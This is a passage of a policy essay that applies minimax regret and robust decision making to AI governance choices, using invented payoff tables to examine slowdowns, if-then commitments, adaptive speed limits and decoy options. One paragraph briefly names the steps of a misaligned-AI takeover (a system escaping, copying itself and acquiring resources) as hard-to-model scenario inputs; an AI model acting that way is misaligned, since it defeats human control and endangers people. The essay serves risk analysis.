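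The April 2026 RAND review of forecasts would push planners further in this direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. They suggest concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. A century without transformative AI is plausible but hardly challenging, so this filter would tend to remove the one scenario in which preparation is mostly wasted. The filter suits contingency planning, where an agency prepares a separate response to each danger, but it is a poor way to choose scenarios for a regret table. Sarma and colleagues note that preparations for hard cases often prove useful in easier ones, but planners can measure how much waste that avoids only if the table includes the scenario without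 transformative AI.

### What a model of AI could contain

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would apply robust decision making to AI governance. Its author wants somebody to build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of scenarios, so that think tanks can test their policies and prepare for surprises. For example, the effects of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would depend on whether the island's chip factories survived, what the American government had stockpiled and how the Dutch government treated exports of chip-making machines. These factors combine into far more cases than a panel of experts could work through. The author wrote of such exploratory modelling, "I'm not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance at the moment."

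That was a little too strong. Gan's work on compute shares compared thousands of options under simulated technologies, and RAND published a large simulation of competition over AGI in the same year. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies, one with a lead in AI, using thousands of combinations of inputs drawn from wide ranges. In some runs the follower catches up, but in others the leader's gains pay for more hardware and wider use of AI, and the gap grows until the follower can no longer close it. The follower can do much more about this while the gap is small. But Sytsma's model concerns broad strategy, and the proposal also calls for models detailed enough to show a particular think tank whom to call in a particular crisis. The author may well have been right on that narrower point.

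The proposal compares its method to preparing for a game of Othello. Guessing the opponent's most likely moves is useless once the opponent plays something else, so it is better to test a general strategy on billions of simulated games. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Othello has fixed rules, and a simulation that follows them can produce any possible game. Nobody knows the rules that would govern an AI race, and every run of a model shares whatever its builder got wrong or left out. The author acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that several think tanks adapting the same base model may all fail in the same way.

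Sytsma's model shows how much an omission can matter. It assumes that AI systems are reliable enough to use and can fully replace human labour, and it leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Sytsma therefore presents the findings as conditional on society handling those problems. If an analyst used this model to calculate the payoffs for a regret table, money diverted to safety would reduce growth in the table and prevent nothing. Full speed would have little or no regret in any run, and a million runs instead of a thousand would make that result look better supported without adding the missing risks.

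Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the AGI race to cover risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Modellers have real data on some parts of a race, including the supply of chips, the growth of computing power and how quickly followers have copied leaders. For these parts, it is feasible to do what Sarma and colleagues want, which is to have independent teams attack the core assumptions of influential AI models and compare the models' predictions with what happens.

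Generating scenarios by computer is much harder for a takeover by misaligned AI. The climate researchers could discard inputs that failed to reproduce fifty years of history, but there are no past AI takeovers to check a model against. A modeller can represent the steps, such as a system escaping, copying itself and acquiring resources, but has to guess most of the probabilities that link them. The modeller might instead draw the overall probability of takeover from the whole range between 0 and 100 per cent. If payoffs change linearly with that probability, only the two ends of the range affect the choice under minimax regret, even if the computer draws thousands of values in between.

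Robust decision making is more useful here if the analyst reports thresholds instead of a winner. In the version of the base table with e, Full speed is best when e is below about 0.15, Moderate safety when it is between 0.15 and 0.49, and Heavy preparation when it is above 0.49. These thresholds depend on the payoffs but not on the range or the number of draws. The government still has to judge where e falls relative to them.

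## Waiting, learning and changing course

A government that can't judge how much depends on safety work may prefer to find out before it chooses a strategy. Suppose it has another option, Wait-and-learn, in which it funds monitoring, avoids large commitments, and starts heavy preparation once there are clear signs that transformative AI is close. The payoffs, again invented, are 46 if transformative AI never comes, 50 if safety work decides the outcome, and 2 in the doom scenario, which give regrets of 4, 10 and 1. Wait-and-learn therefore wins, with a maximum regret of 10 against 20 for Moderate safety.

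The payoff of 50 depends on the signs appearing in time. An analyst might add a scenario in which powerful AI arrives without warning and safety work again decides the outcome. The original strategies still score 5, 40 and 60, because they don't rely on a warning, but waiting scores only 10.

| Regrets | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Wait-and-learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 0 | 6 | 25 | 4 |
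| Safety work decides the outcome, with warning | 55 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Safety work decides the outcome, without warning | 55 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Doom whatever we do | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Maximum regret** | **55** | **20** | **25** | **50** |

With the sudden-arrival row added, moderate safety wins. The new row has the same values as the row above it for the three original strategies, so it would change nothing if waiting were not an option. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the analyst includes sudden arrival. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out a sudden jump in capability, and an analyst who did the same here would recommend waiting.

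Expected value can favour waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that transformative AI never comes, and that safety work decides the outcome if it does come. Waiting then has the highest average payoff as long as fewer than 27.5 per cent of arrivals would come without warning. Minimax regret rules out waiting even if only one in a million arrivals would come without warning.

The verdict also depends on which options are available. If the Verified halt is one of them, waiting has a regret of 45 in the scenario with warning, and Heavy preparation has the smallest maximum regret, 35, even if the analyst leaves out sudden arrival. Halpern and Leung's delivery robot has the same problem. Checking the box of cupcakes first had the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If the robot is also offered a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the maximum regret of checking rises to 14,999.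 The robot then continues without checking, which has a maximum regret of 10,000, even though it never takes the gamble.

Waiting is also useful only if it teaches something. Gans (2024) shows that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if it can be reversed, because problems come to light sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about the risks over time, it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In the table without sudden arrival, waiting beats Moderate safety only if it scores above 40 when safety work decides the outcome. It might not score that high for a government that learned little by watching.

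### Plans that the rule later abandons

A government that waits also has to carry out its plan when the time comes, and by then the plan may no longer be the best option under minimax regret. While the Verified halt was available, Heavy preparation was the best option under the rule. Suppose the chance of a halt then passes, as everybody expected, before the preparation begins. Only the three original options remain, and Moderate safety is now best, with a maximum regret of 20 against 25 for Heavy preparation. No payoff has changed and nobody has learned anything about AI. Making a plan that one must later abandon under the same rule, although nothing unexpected has happened, is called *dynamic inconsistency*.

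*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) shows that other decision rules share this problem with minimax regret. If a decision-maker considers only the options and events that are still possible, their choices can be fully consistent over time only if those choices don't depend on unchosen options. Any rule that lets unchosen options affect the choice will therefore produce such reversals in some problems.

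In one of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell a stock now, for a gain of 0, or hold it. The price then rises by 5 or falls by 7. If the investor keeps holding, the total gain is 19 or 1 after a rise, and 4 or −16 after a fall. Selling after a fall fixes the loss at 7. At the start, the minimax-regret plan is to hold the stock and sell if it falls. The last column below still includes selling at the start in the comparison, even after that chance has passed.

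| What the investor does after a fall | Maximum regret of the plan, at the start | Maximum regret after the fall | The same, with the lost chance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds on | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Sells | 11 | 11 | 11 |

When the price does fall, an investor following the rule holds on, despite having planned to sell in that case. At the start, a second fall would have left the investor 16 points worse off than selling immediately. After the first fall, selling at the start is no longer an option and the best remaining alternative is a loss of 7, so the same second fall has a regret of only 9.

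An AI developer that plans to keep building and to stop if tests reveal a danger could reverse its plan in the same way. By the time the tests reveal one, never building the system is no longer an option, so the regret of continuing is no longer measured against that safer choice. Stopping would also mean giving up a large investment.

### Keeping lost options in the benchmark

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) considers measuring regret against all the options available at the start, including those since lost. Under this measure, the investor would sell after the fall. The government would keep the halt's 95 points as its benchmark and carry out Heavy preparation, which has a maximum regret of 35, compared with 55 for Moderate safety.

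They prove that a fixed benchmark prevents reversals as long as no new information arrives. Each option's regret stays the same, and the only change is that some options can no longer be chosen. If the option with the smallest maximum regret is still available, it is still the best.

The paper's main example is a student with an exam in two days. In numbers that meet the paper's conditions, each day of play is worth 10 points. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns 25 points and never studying loses 15. On the first day, playing and then studying has a maximum regret of 15, while studying on both days and playing on both days each have 20. She chooses the smallest maximum regret, so she plays and plans to study the next day. On the second day, her maximum regret is 10 if she studies, because the exam may be easy, and 5 if she plays, because it may be hard, so she plays again. If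 she still compared her results with studying on both days, which is no longer possible, her maximum regret would be 15 for studying and 20 for playing, and she would study.

New information can bring the reversals back. In another version, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard or easy. She had planned to study on the second day, but whichever answer she gets, she prefers to play. Halpern and Leung give conditions on the student's beliefs that rule this out, but real beliefs often don't meet such conditions.

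Consequentialists object that a lost option gives no reason to act. If regret counted lost options, two governments with the same three options and the same evidence would act differently just because one of them could once have arranged a halt. This is the problem of unattainable benchmarks again, since neither government can arrange a halt now.

It is also unclear when to start counting lost options. An analyst who drew up the table a year later would not have included the halt. Halpern and Leung suggest that options lost recently might deserve more weight than those lost long ago. If the government multiplies every shortfall from the halt by a weight that fades over time, it stays with Heavy preparation until the weight drops below about 45 per cent and then switches to Moderate safety, so the fading only delays the reversal.

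### Committing in advance

The government could instead bind itself to Heavy preparation while the halt is still available, for example by passing a law or signing long contracts. It would then be unable to reverse itself later.

The objection is that binding commitments are hard to make and can be harmful when they work. A later government that uses the same rule will see Heavy preparation as a mistake, and a legislature can usually repeal its own laws. If the commitment holds, it prevents the government from acting on what it has learned, even though it waited in order to learn. The law can allow for new evidence, but only for the kinds its drafters foresaw.

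A government that can't bind itself can still predict its own behaviour. Hayashi calls this *sophistication*. The decision-maker works backwards from the last choice and picks the best option now, treating later decisions as fixed. Here the government knows that if it rejects the halt, it will end up with Moderate safety, whatever it plans today. So it compares only those two options and chooses the halt.

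With the same payoffs and the same rule, the government ends up with Heavy preparation if it can bind itself, with Moderate safety if it doesn't look ahead, and with the halt if it looks ahead but can't bind itself. An analyst who presents a single regret table has to say which of these three cases it applies to.

Sophistication treats a person's future selves as strangers, which Hayashi admits looks odd. It is less odd for a government, because an election may put different people in charge. But if those people don't use minimax regret, the backward calculation requires a forecast of their political decisions.

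### A speed limit that adapts

Some economists have looked for rules that a regulator would still want to follow later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm, such as an AI company, that decides how far to scale up a technology over time. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. People learn by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays any benefits.

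The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. To find the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. With ℓₜ for the scale in period t, V for society's expected payoff from that scale given the evidence so far, and β for the discount factor, it maximises

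E[V(ℓ₁) + βV(ℓ₂) + β²V(ℓ₃) + …], where the scale can never fall.

They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, across the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. The firm might know no more than the regulator, in which case no rule can beat direct control. The harder step is to show that the speed limit never does worse than direct control. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it must value the chance to hold back in case bad news arrives. Society benefits from the delay too, because it is more cautious than the firm.

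The speed limit is also consistent over time. Whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't find a new rule that would be at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, no other rule has both this property and the best guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) had reached a similar result in *Robust Technology Regulation* for an "adaptive sandbox", which also leaves the firm free up to a limit that changes with the evidence.

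This is a strong result, but it doesn't justify minimax regret. The guarantee concerns society's payoff, not its regret, and the worst case covers only the firm's information and preferences. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that full use of a technology gains society 1 point a year if it is safe and loses it 3 points a year if it is harmful. There are two years left, and waiting through the first reveals the truth. The regulator should allow full use at once if the chance of harm is below one in seven, and should otherwise hold the cap at zero for a year. The regulator therefore can't set the cap without judging whether the chance is above or below one in seven.

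The model has a single firm, so it doesn't cover a rival country that ignores the speed limit. The limit also can't speed up a firm that is more cautious than society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, and they think AI may still be some distance from needing one. They add that slowing down gives time to reduce the danger, and that a modified speed limit remains the best rule when the technology can become safer over time.

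### Proposals that keep options open

Several AI policy proposals try to gain the benefits of waiting without being caught unprepared. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build their ability to regulate. They want reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, information-sharing between allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, the capacity to test new models before release, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and companies very little.

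Stronger rules are triggered when the need for them becomes clear. Winter and Bullock warn that a government will probably be too late if it starts building its capacity only when the risks are unmistakable. The same warning applies to the rules, because a well-staffed agency is of limited use if legislators wait for proof before they let it act.

The base table can show what the proposal has to achieve. Suppose Prepared waiting, which adds this capacity to Wait-and-learn, scores 43 if transformative AI never comes, 55 if it arrives with warning, 42 if it arrives without warning and 1 in the doom scenario. Its regrets are then 7, 5, 18 and 2, so it beats Moderate safety because its maximum regret is 18 rather than 20. It would still win if its regret in the no-AI scenario rose to 19, so its low cost does not decide the result. But if it scored below 40 when AI arrived without warning, Moderate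 safety would win. Supporters therefore need to show that the new institutions could act quickly with little notice, which is harder than showing that they are cheap.

Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes justify almost any measure that improves the odds even slightly. That argument alone would support heavy preparation today. Their better reason for holding back is that nobody yet knows which rules would work, so early rules could be badly designed and hard to remove.

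In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about a different danger, that a race between states, each expecting the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage, could end in war. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

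This work can begin before any warning sign appears, so a late trigger is less of a problem. But it protects mainly against conflict between states. In a scenario where a company loses control of its own system, a resilient AI industry might not help much, and the strategy doesn't slow development to leave more time for safety work.

*If-then commitments* have the most explicit triggers. A developer promises that if its models reach a specified capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, it will apply specified safeguards, or stop until it has them. Until then, it has to test its models for that capability and prepare the safeguards. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In theory, the developer bears the main burden only in the scenarios where the danger is real.

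The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. In the scenario that Gan uses to study risk ceilings, without further safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. That research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 months. Development at full speed takes only 18. The trigger therefore has to come long before the dangerous model exists, or the company has to pause for a long time afterwards. A late pause also can't undo the risk a company has already run, and models already in use remain dangerous during it.

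Inspectors can check a pause by confirming that no one is using computing power to train or improve models. A risk ceiling is much harder to enforce, because outside assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe. A trigger based on computing power is easier to observe than one based on risk, but it may fire for a harmless model or miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power.

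An if-then commitment is also the kind of plan that someone using minimax regret tends to abandon. The developer makes the promise while stopping is hypothetical, and has to keep it when stopping is expensive and the earlier alternatives are gone. A promise that the developer can rewrite alone gives little protection against this. A regulator or a contract could make it more binding, but the developer would lose some freedom to respond to new evidence.

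Setting the trigger earlier reduces the danger of acting too late but produces more false alarms. A government that chooses Prepared waiting seems able to tolerate quite a few. The option's maximum regret of 18 comes from sudden arrival, so false alarms could add another 11 points of regret in the scenario without transformative AI before that maximum rose. This assumes that repeated false alarms don't make officials slower to respond to later alarms.

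## How advocates can shape scenarios and options

Small changes to the table have reversed most of the verdicts so far, and the people who propose entries for it are often campaigning for one of the strategies. Anderson and Zachary worried about this in the case of firms that submit projects to a public planner. As they showed, a new option with the right payoffs can make any strategy win if that strategy is the sole best in some scenario. An advocate could proceed as follows:

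- pick a scenario in which the favoured strategy is the sole best;
- invent an option that beats it there by at least as much as its largest regret in any other scenario;
- make the invented option so bad elsewhere that its own maximum regret is larger than that margin.

The favoured strategy's maximum regret then equals the margin. Every other strategy was already behind it in the chosen scenario, so each now has a larger regret there.

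In the base table, Full speed is the sole best option if transformative AI never comes, and its largest regret elsewhere is 55. An invented option that scores 105 in the no-AI scenario and 0 in the others is therefore certain to make Full speed win. (The formula in Anderson and Zachary's proof sets the margin too low for some tables. Here it would give 53 instead of 105, and Moderate safety would still win. Their conclusion holds once the margin is large enough.)

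The advocate can often succeed with less. Suppose supporters of speed propose All-out acceleration, which would remove every restriction on data centres, power stations and AI products. They promise a payoff of 100 if transformative AI never comes, 0 if safety work decides the outcome and 5 in the doom scenario. These payoffs are invented, like the others.

| Regrets | Benchmark | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | All-out acceleration |
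|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 100 | 50 | 56 | 75 | 0 |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 60 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Doom whatever we do | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **Maximum regret** | | **55** | **56** | **75** | **60** |

Full speed wins by one point. The crash programme in medicine and energy had the same effect, but All-out acceleration is harder to recognise as a decoy because it looks like a bolder version of a strategy already under consideration.

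### Rival decoys

Supporters of Heavy preparation could respond by proposing the Verified halt.

| Options added to the base table | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Verified halt | All-out acceleration | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 20 | 25 | – | – | Moderate safety |
| All-out acceleration | 55 | 56 | 75 | – | 60 | Full speed |
| Verified halt | 90 | 55 | 35 | 40 | – | Heavy preparation |
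| Both | 90 | 56 | 75 | 90 | 95 | Moderate safety |

With both options included, the choice returns to Moderate safety, although its maximum regret is now 56 instead of 20. This result depends on how much each side promises. If the halt's supporters claim 120 points for it in the safety scenario instead of 95, Heavy preparation wins. If they keep to 95 and their opponents raise the promise for acceleration from 100 to 135, Full speed wins, with a maximum regret of 90 against 91 for the runner-up. Each side has a reason to exaggerate, and the verdict can favor whichever side does so last.

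An honest proposal affects the calculation in the same way as a decoy. MIRI's researchers favour a halt because they think it would prevent extinction, but adding it to the table would still help Heavy preparation.

### What public arguments put in the table

Public arguments about AI seldom include payoffs, but they draw attention to particular strategies and futures. None of the arguments below is a minimax regret analysis, but an analyst who used each one's options and scenarios to run one would get different answers.

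*AI 2027*, with its racing and slowdown endings, appeared in April 2025. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A week later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four ways to slow development in the United States. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

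Others argue that the United States must lead in AI or lose to China. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which criticizes this aim, describes beating China to AGI as a key part of many AI strategies. The last row of the table gives the argument in its simplest form.

| Argument | Options considered | Futures considered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Keep racing, or slow down | Superhuman AI arrives and may be misaligned, with a Chinese rival close behind | AI that stalls, or is safe without a slowdown |
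| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Develop the tools for a later slowdown | Automated AI research speeds up progress by an unknown amount | A slowdown now, a ban, and how pacing would work |
| AI Futures Project's four options | A pause, minimum computing shares for customers and safety, older models for AI research, or a limit on risk | AI automates coding and then advances quickly, while China either regulates or races | An estimate of the benefits that delay would postpone |
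| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments | AI helps to build its successors, and rivals may catch up | An outright halt |
| Lead or lose to China | Race, or fall behind | The first country to reach AGI keeps its advantage | Loss of control by the winner, a temporary slowdown, and an agreement |

In a regret table, the two endings of *AI 2027* would be two options in a single scenario, because they differ in what an American company chooses to do. Humans keep control only in the ending where the company slows down, so slowing down wins under any sensible rule. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation, and warns against relying too heavily on one scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), separates choices from circumstances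 more carefully. Its five futures exclude any intervention by the UK government, so officials can test the same policy in each. GO-Science also expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, so a policy's largest regret could occur in a combination that nobody listed.

The choice of payoff can have the same effect as removing a scenario. The AI Futures Project's post on pacing concentrates on minimising existential risk. If an analyst counted nothing else, every strategy would score the same in the scenario where transformative AI never comes, because there would be no risk to reduce. That scenario would then have no influence on the result, and the base table's choice would change to Heavy preparation. The post's focus is reasonable for a discussion of how to slow down, but an analyst deciding whether to slow down also needs to count what would be lost by doing so if the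 danger never appeared.

Under one AI Futures Project proposal, companies could use AI for their own AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The group expects this to slow development most where progress would otherwise be fastest. The rule might therefore do little harm if AI does not rapidly improve itself, so people who doubt that it will do so have less reason to object.

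### Adding China to the table

The base table has a real gap because it omits the scenario behind the argument about China, in which China takes a lasting lead if the United States slows down. If we add this as a fourth scenario, with invented payoffs of 60 for Full speed, 30 for Moderate safety and 5 for Heavy preparation, the regrets there are 0, 30 and 55. Moderate safety still wins, because its maximum regret across all four scenarios is 30, compared with 55 for each of the other options. It would lose to Full speed only if its regret in the China scenario were more than 55.

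Leaving out either danger changes the result. If the analyst includes China but leaves out the scenario in which safety work matters, Full speed has zero regret in every remaining scenario. If the analyst leaves out both China and the no-AI scenario, Heavy preparation wins with a maximum regret of 3. Adding back only the China scenario makes Moderate safety the choice again.

The main disagreement is therefore about how much a slower United States would lose. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. In its view, the United States could use that time to work on safety and speed up again if China came close. Stronger security might lengthen the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models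 from a determined state.

MIRI estimated that China would need only about six months, which leaves much less room for a slowdown. Sytsma's simulations, in which a leader sometimes pulls too far ahead to catch, are another reason to take the loss seriously. The essay on scenario scrutiny asks what a country would do with a one-year lead in AGI, and whether it could use that year to secure anything lasting. Advocates of racing need to answer these questions to justify a regret above 55.

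Another way to include a rival is to limit the options. Gan's 12-month limit on delay stands in for China, which isn't in the model. The limit would exclude a policy that delayed development by 13 months, however much safer it was. In a regret table, that policy would remain an option, and the analyst would have to estimate the harm from the extra month. Gan also had to add an option when turning the proposals of the AI Futures Project and Amodei into six rules for a company's computing power. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause gives all computing power to customers, and Gan includes a second version in which the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety research.

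### Who is choosing, and from what

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as unable to risk slowing down alone. A joint slowdown isn't an option for a company that decides by itself. To make it an option, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need in order to control the pace of AI development.

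The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and an analyst would need more detail to assign the request a payoff. If the tools worked, a joint slowdown would become feasible and could change the government's choice among the other strategies, as the Verified halt did.

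Other people have proposed options that these arguments leave out. A public statement with more than 50,000 signatures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would address misuse by customers, but not the danger from systems companies use internally. The Institute for Progress proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only when that research passes a risk threshold, so the policy would sacrifice less if the danger never appeared.

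Amodei presents his position as a middle way. He thinks that building AI too fast is reckless, and that not building it would lose the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A middle option often does well under minimax regret if the table includes, for each extreme, a scenario in which it does badly. Which option looks like the middle one depends on the extremes the analyst includes. A one-year pause looks moderate next to a permanent ban, but drastic if the longest alternative is a one-month delay.

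*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Taken literally, this leaves little room for scenarios in which AI is safe or disastrous whatever anyone does. Removing those two scenarios from the four-scenario table wouldn't change the choice of Moderate safety, as long as the no-AI scenario stays in.

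Three state legislators went further in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. An analyst should represent this claim by listing other strategies too and giving them low payoffs in scenarios where the danger is real, so that critics can dispute those payoffs. If pacing were the only option listed, it would have zero regret in every scenario, whatever its payoffs.

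Selective lists aren't evidence of bad faith. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. Someone who expects AI to automate research within two years has little reason to write about a century without transformative AI. Some advocates also point out weaknesses in their own side's case. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports efforts to make restraint possible, but urges other supporters to admit its trade-offs and accept that new evidence could count against it.

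### Decoys and human judgement

People who read a regret table may also be swayed by a different kind of decoy. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers. When they added a product that was clearly worse than one of the originals but not clearly worse than the other, more people chose the original that was clearly better than the added product. In 1989 Itamar Simonson found a related *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a new alternative makes it the middle choice.

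Later attempts to reproduce the first effect often failed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when researchers described every feature with a number. It usually disappeared when people could see or taste what they were choosing. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to find it in most of their experiments with pictures and verbal descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option is plainly worse and not already having a strong preference.

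These experiments mostly concerned consumer products, so they are weak evidence about how ministers choose AI policy. Ministers and their advisers often already have strong preferences. But a payoff table describes every option with numbers, the format in which researchers have found the effect most reliably.

Neither the uglier pen nor the kind of decoy used in 1982 can change a minimax regret choice, but options such as All-out acceleration, which are best in one scenario and terrible in another, can. A minister who uses the rule but also looks over the table before deciding could be influenced by both kinds of option.

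### Limiting the opportunities

Fixing the scenarios and options before anyone calculates the regrets stops an analyst from trying additions until the preferred strategy wins. This safeguard is less effective against an advocate who already knows roughly what the payoffs will be, since designing a decoy takes only a few numbers. It also doesn't stop advocates from exaggerating an option's payoffs. All-out acceleration changes the choice only if its payoff in the no-AI scenario is above 99. If an independent assessor lowered that payoff from 100 to 98, Moderate safety would win again, so it helps to have someone other than the proposer estimate the payoffs. The list also has to be reopened when a new option becomes feasible, which gives advocates another opportunity to shape it.

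Letting opponents add scenarios makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient future. The Centre for Future Generations took a milder step when it invited independent experts to comment, in structured sessions, on drafts of *The future of AI*, whose scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Organisers who only invite comments still decide which scenarios make the final list.

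But adding entries can't directly undo a decoy's effect. A new option can raise a benchmark, and a new scenario can raise an option's maximum regret, but neither can lower an option's maximum regret. So once All-out acceleration has raised Moderate safety's maximum regret to 56, opponents can make Moderate safety win again only by adding entries that raise Full speed's maximum regret. An open list therefore also needs a way to remove entries, and somebody has to judge which ones to remove.

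For planners worried about manipulation, Anderson and Zachary suggest median regret, which is measured from the median payoff in each scenario. One extreme promised payoff then has little effect. If regret is measured from the mean, an advocate can still manipulate the result, because a large enough promised payoff can move the mean as far as the advocate likes.

| Versions of All-out acceleration on the menu | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | All-out acceleration | Choice by median regret |
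|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0 | 19 | – | Moderate safety |
| One | 17.5 | 3 | 22 | 22.5 | Moderate safety |
| Two, with the same payoffs | 0 | 6 | 25 | 5 | Full speed |

Under median regret, adding one All-out acceleration option doesn't make Full speed win, but adding two does, even if each scores only 51 in the no-AI scenario. The second version has no effect under ordinary minimax regret because it doesn't change the benchmarks. A planner who uses median regret therefore has to merge options that are nearly the same, and advocates can argue about which ones those are. A single option can also still cause a reversal under median regret in some cases, as the Verified halt showed.

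The AI Futures Project's *scenario scrutiny* tests whether a policy makes sense before anyone gives it a number. The policy's supporters have to write a plausible, detailed story in which it improves the world, asking at each step what happens next and whether the people involved are acting against their own interests. Supporters of All-out acceleration would have to explain how it could be worth twice as much as Full speed in a century without transformative AI. Supporters of the Verified halt would have to explain why a country that could gain by cheating would comply.

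The group found a gap in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers, then realised that much of the technology for verifying the agreement didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

Readers raised two objections to the method. One was that political leaders don't always follow their countries' interests, so a scenario that assumes they will can mislead. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan that needs a major actor to go against its incentives should at least come with a reason to expect that. Another reader thought that scenarios rely on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce, and that writers should say who. Saying who would also help with a regret table, which should include only options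 the decision-maker can carry out.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a detailed story can also make its events seem more likely than they are. The choice of story also affects how a proposal fares. The group tests a law that would make AI companies liable for harm by imagining it in the world of *AI 2027*, where it does little to stop a race or a misaligned system, but accepts that someone more worried about misuse could reject that setting. Even if scrutiny can expose a proposal with no workable story behind it, it can't settle whether All-out acceleration is worth 100 points or 98.

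Reporting every reversal is more useful when the parties can't agree on the lists. Two disputed options produce four menus, and the earlier table gives the choice for each. Ten would produce 1,024, which a computer can check easily, though the analyst would have to summarise the results by the entries that change the choice most often. Leave-one-out tests do the same for scenarios, but they can miss reversals when options are disputed. Someone who started with both additions in the table and removed them one at a time would see Full speed and Heavy preparation win, and might not learn that Moderate safety wins again when both are removed.

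Publishing the reversals makes exaggeration less rewarding, though it doesn't settle which menu is right. If the reversals show that Full speed wins only when All-out acceleration is worth more than 99, a government can ask supporters of acceleration to justify a value that high. It can also ask supporters of the halt to show that other countries would agree to it.
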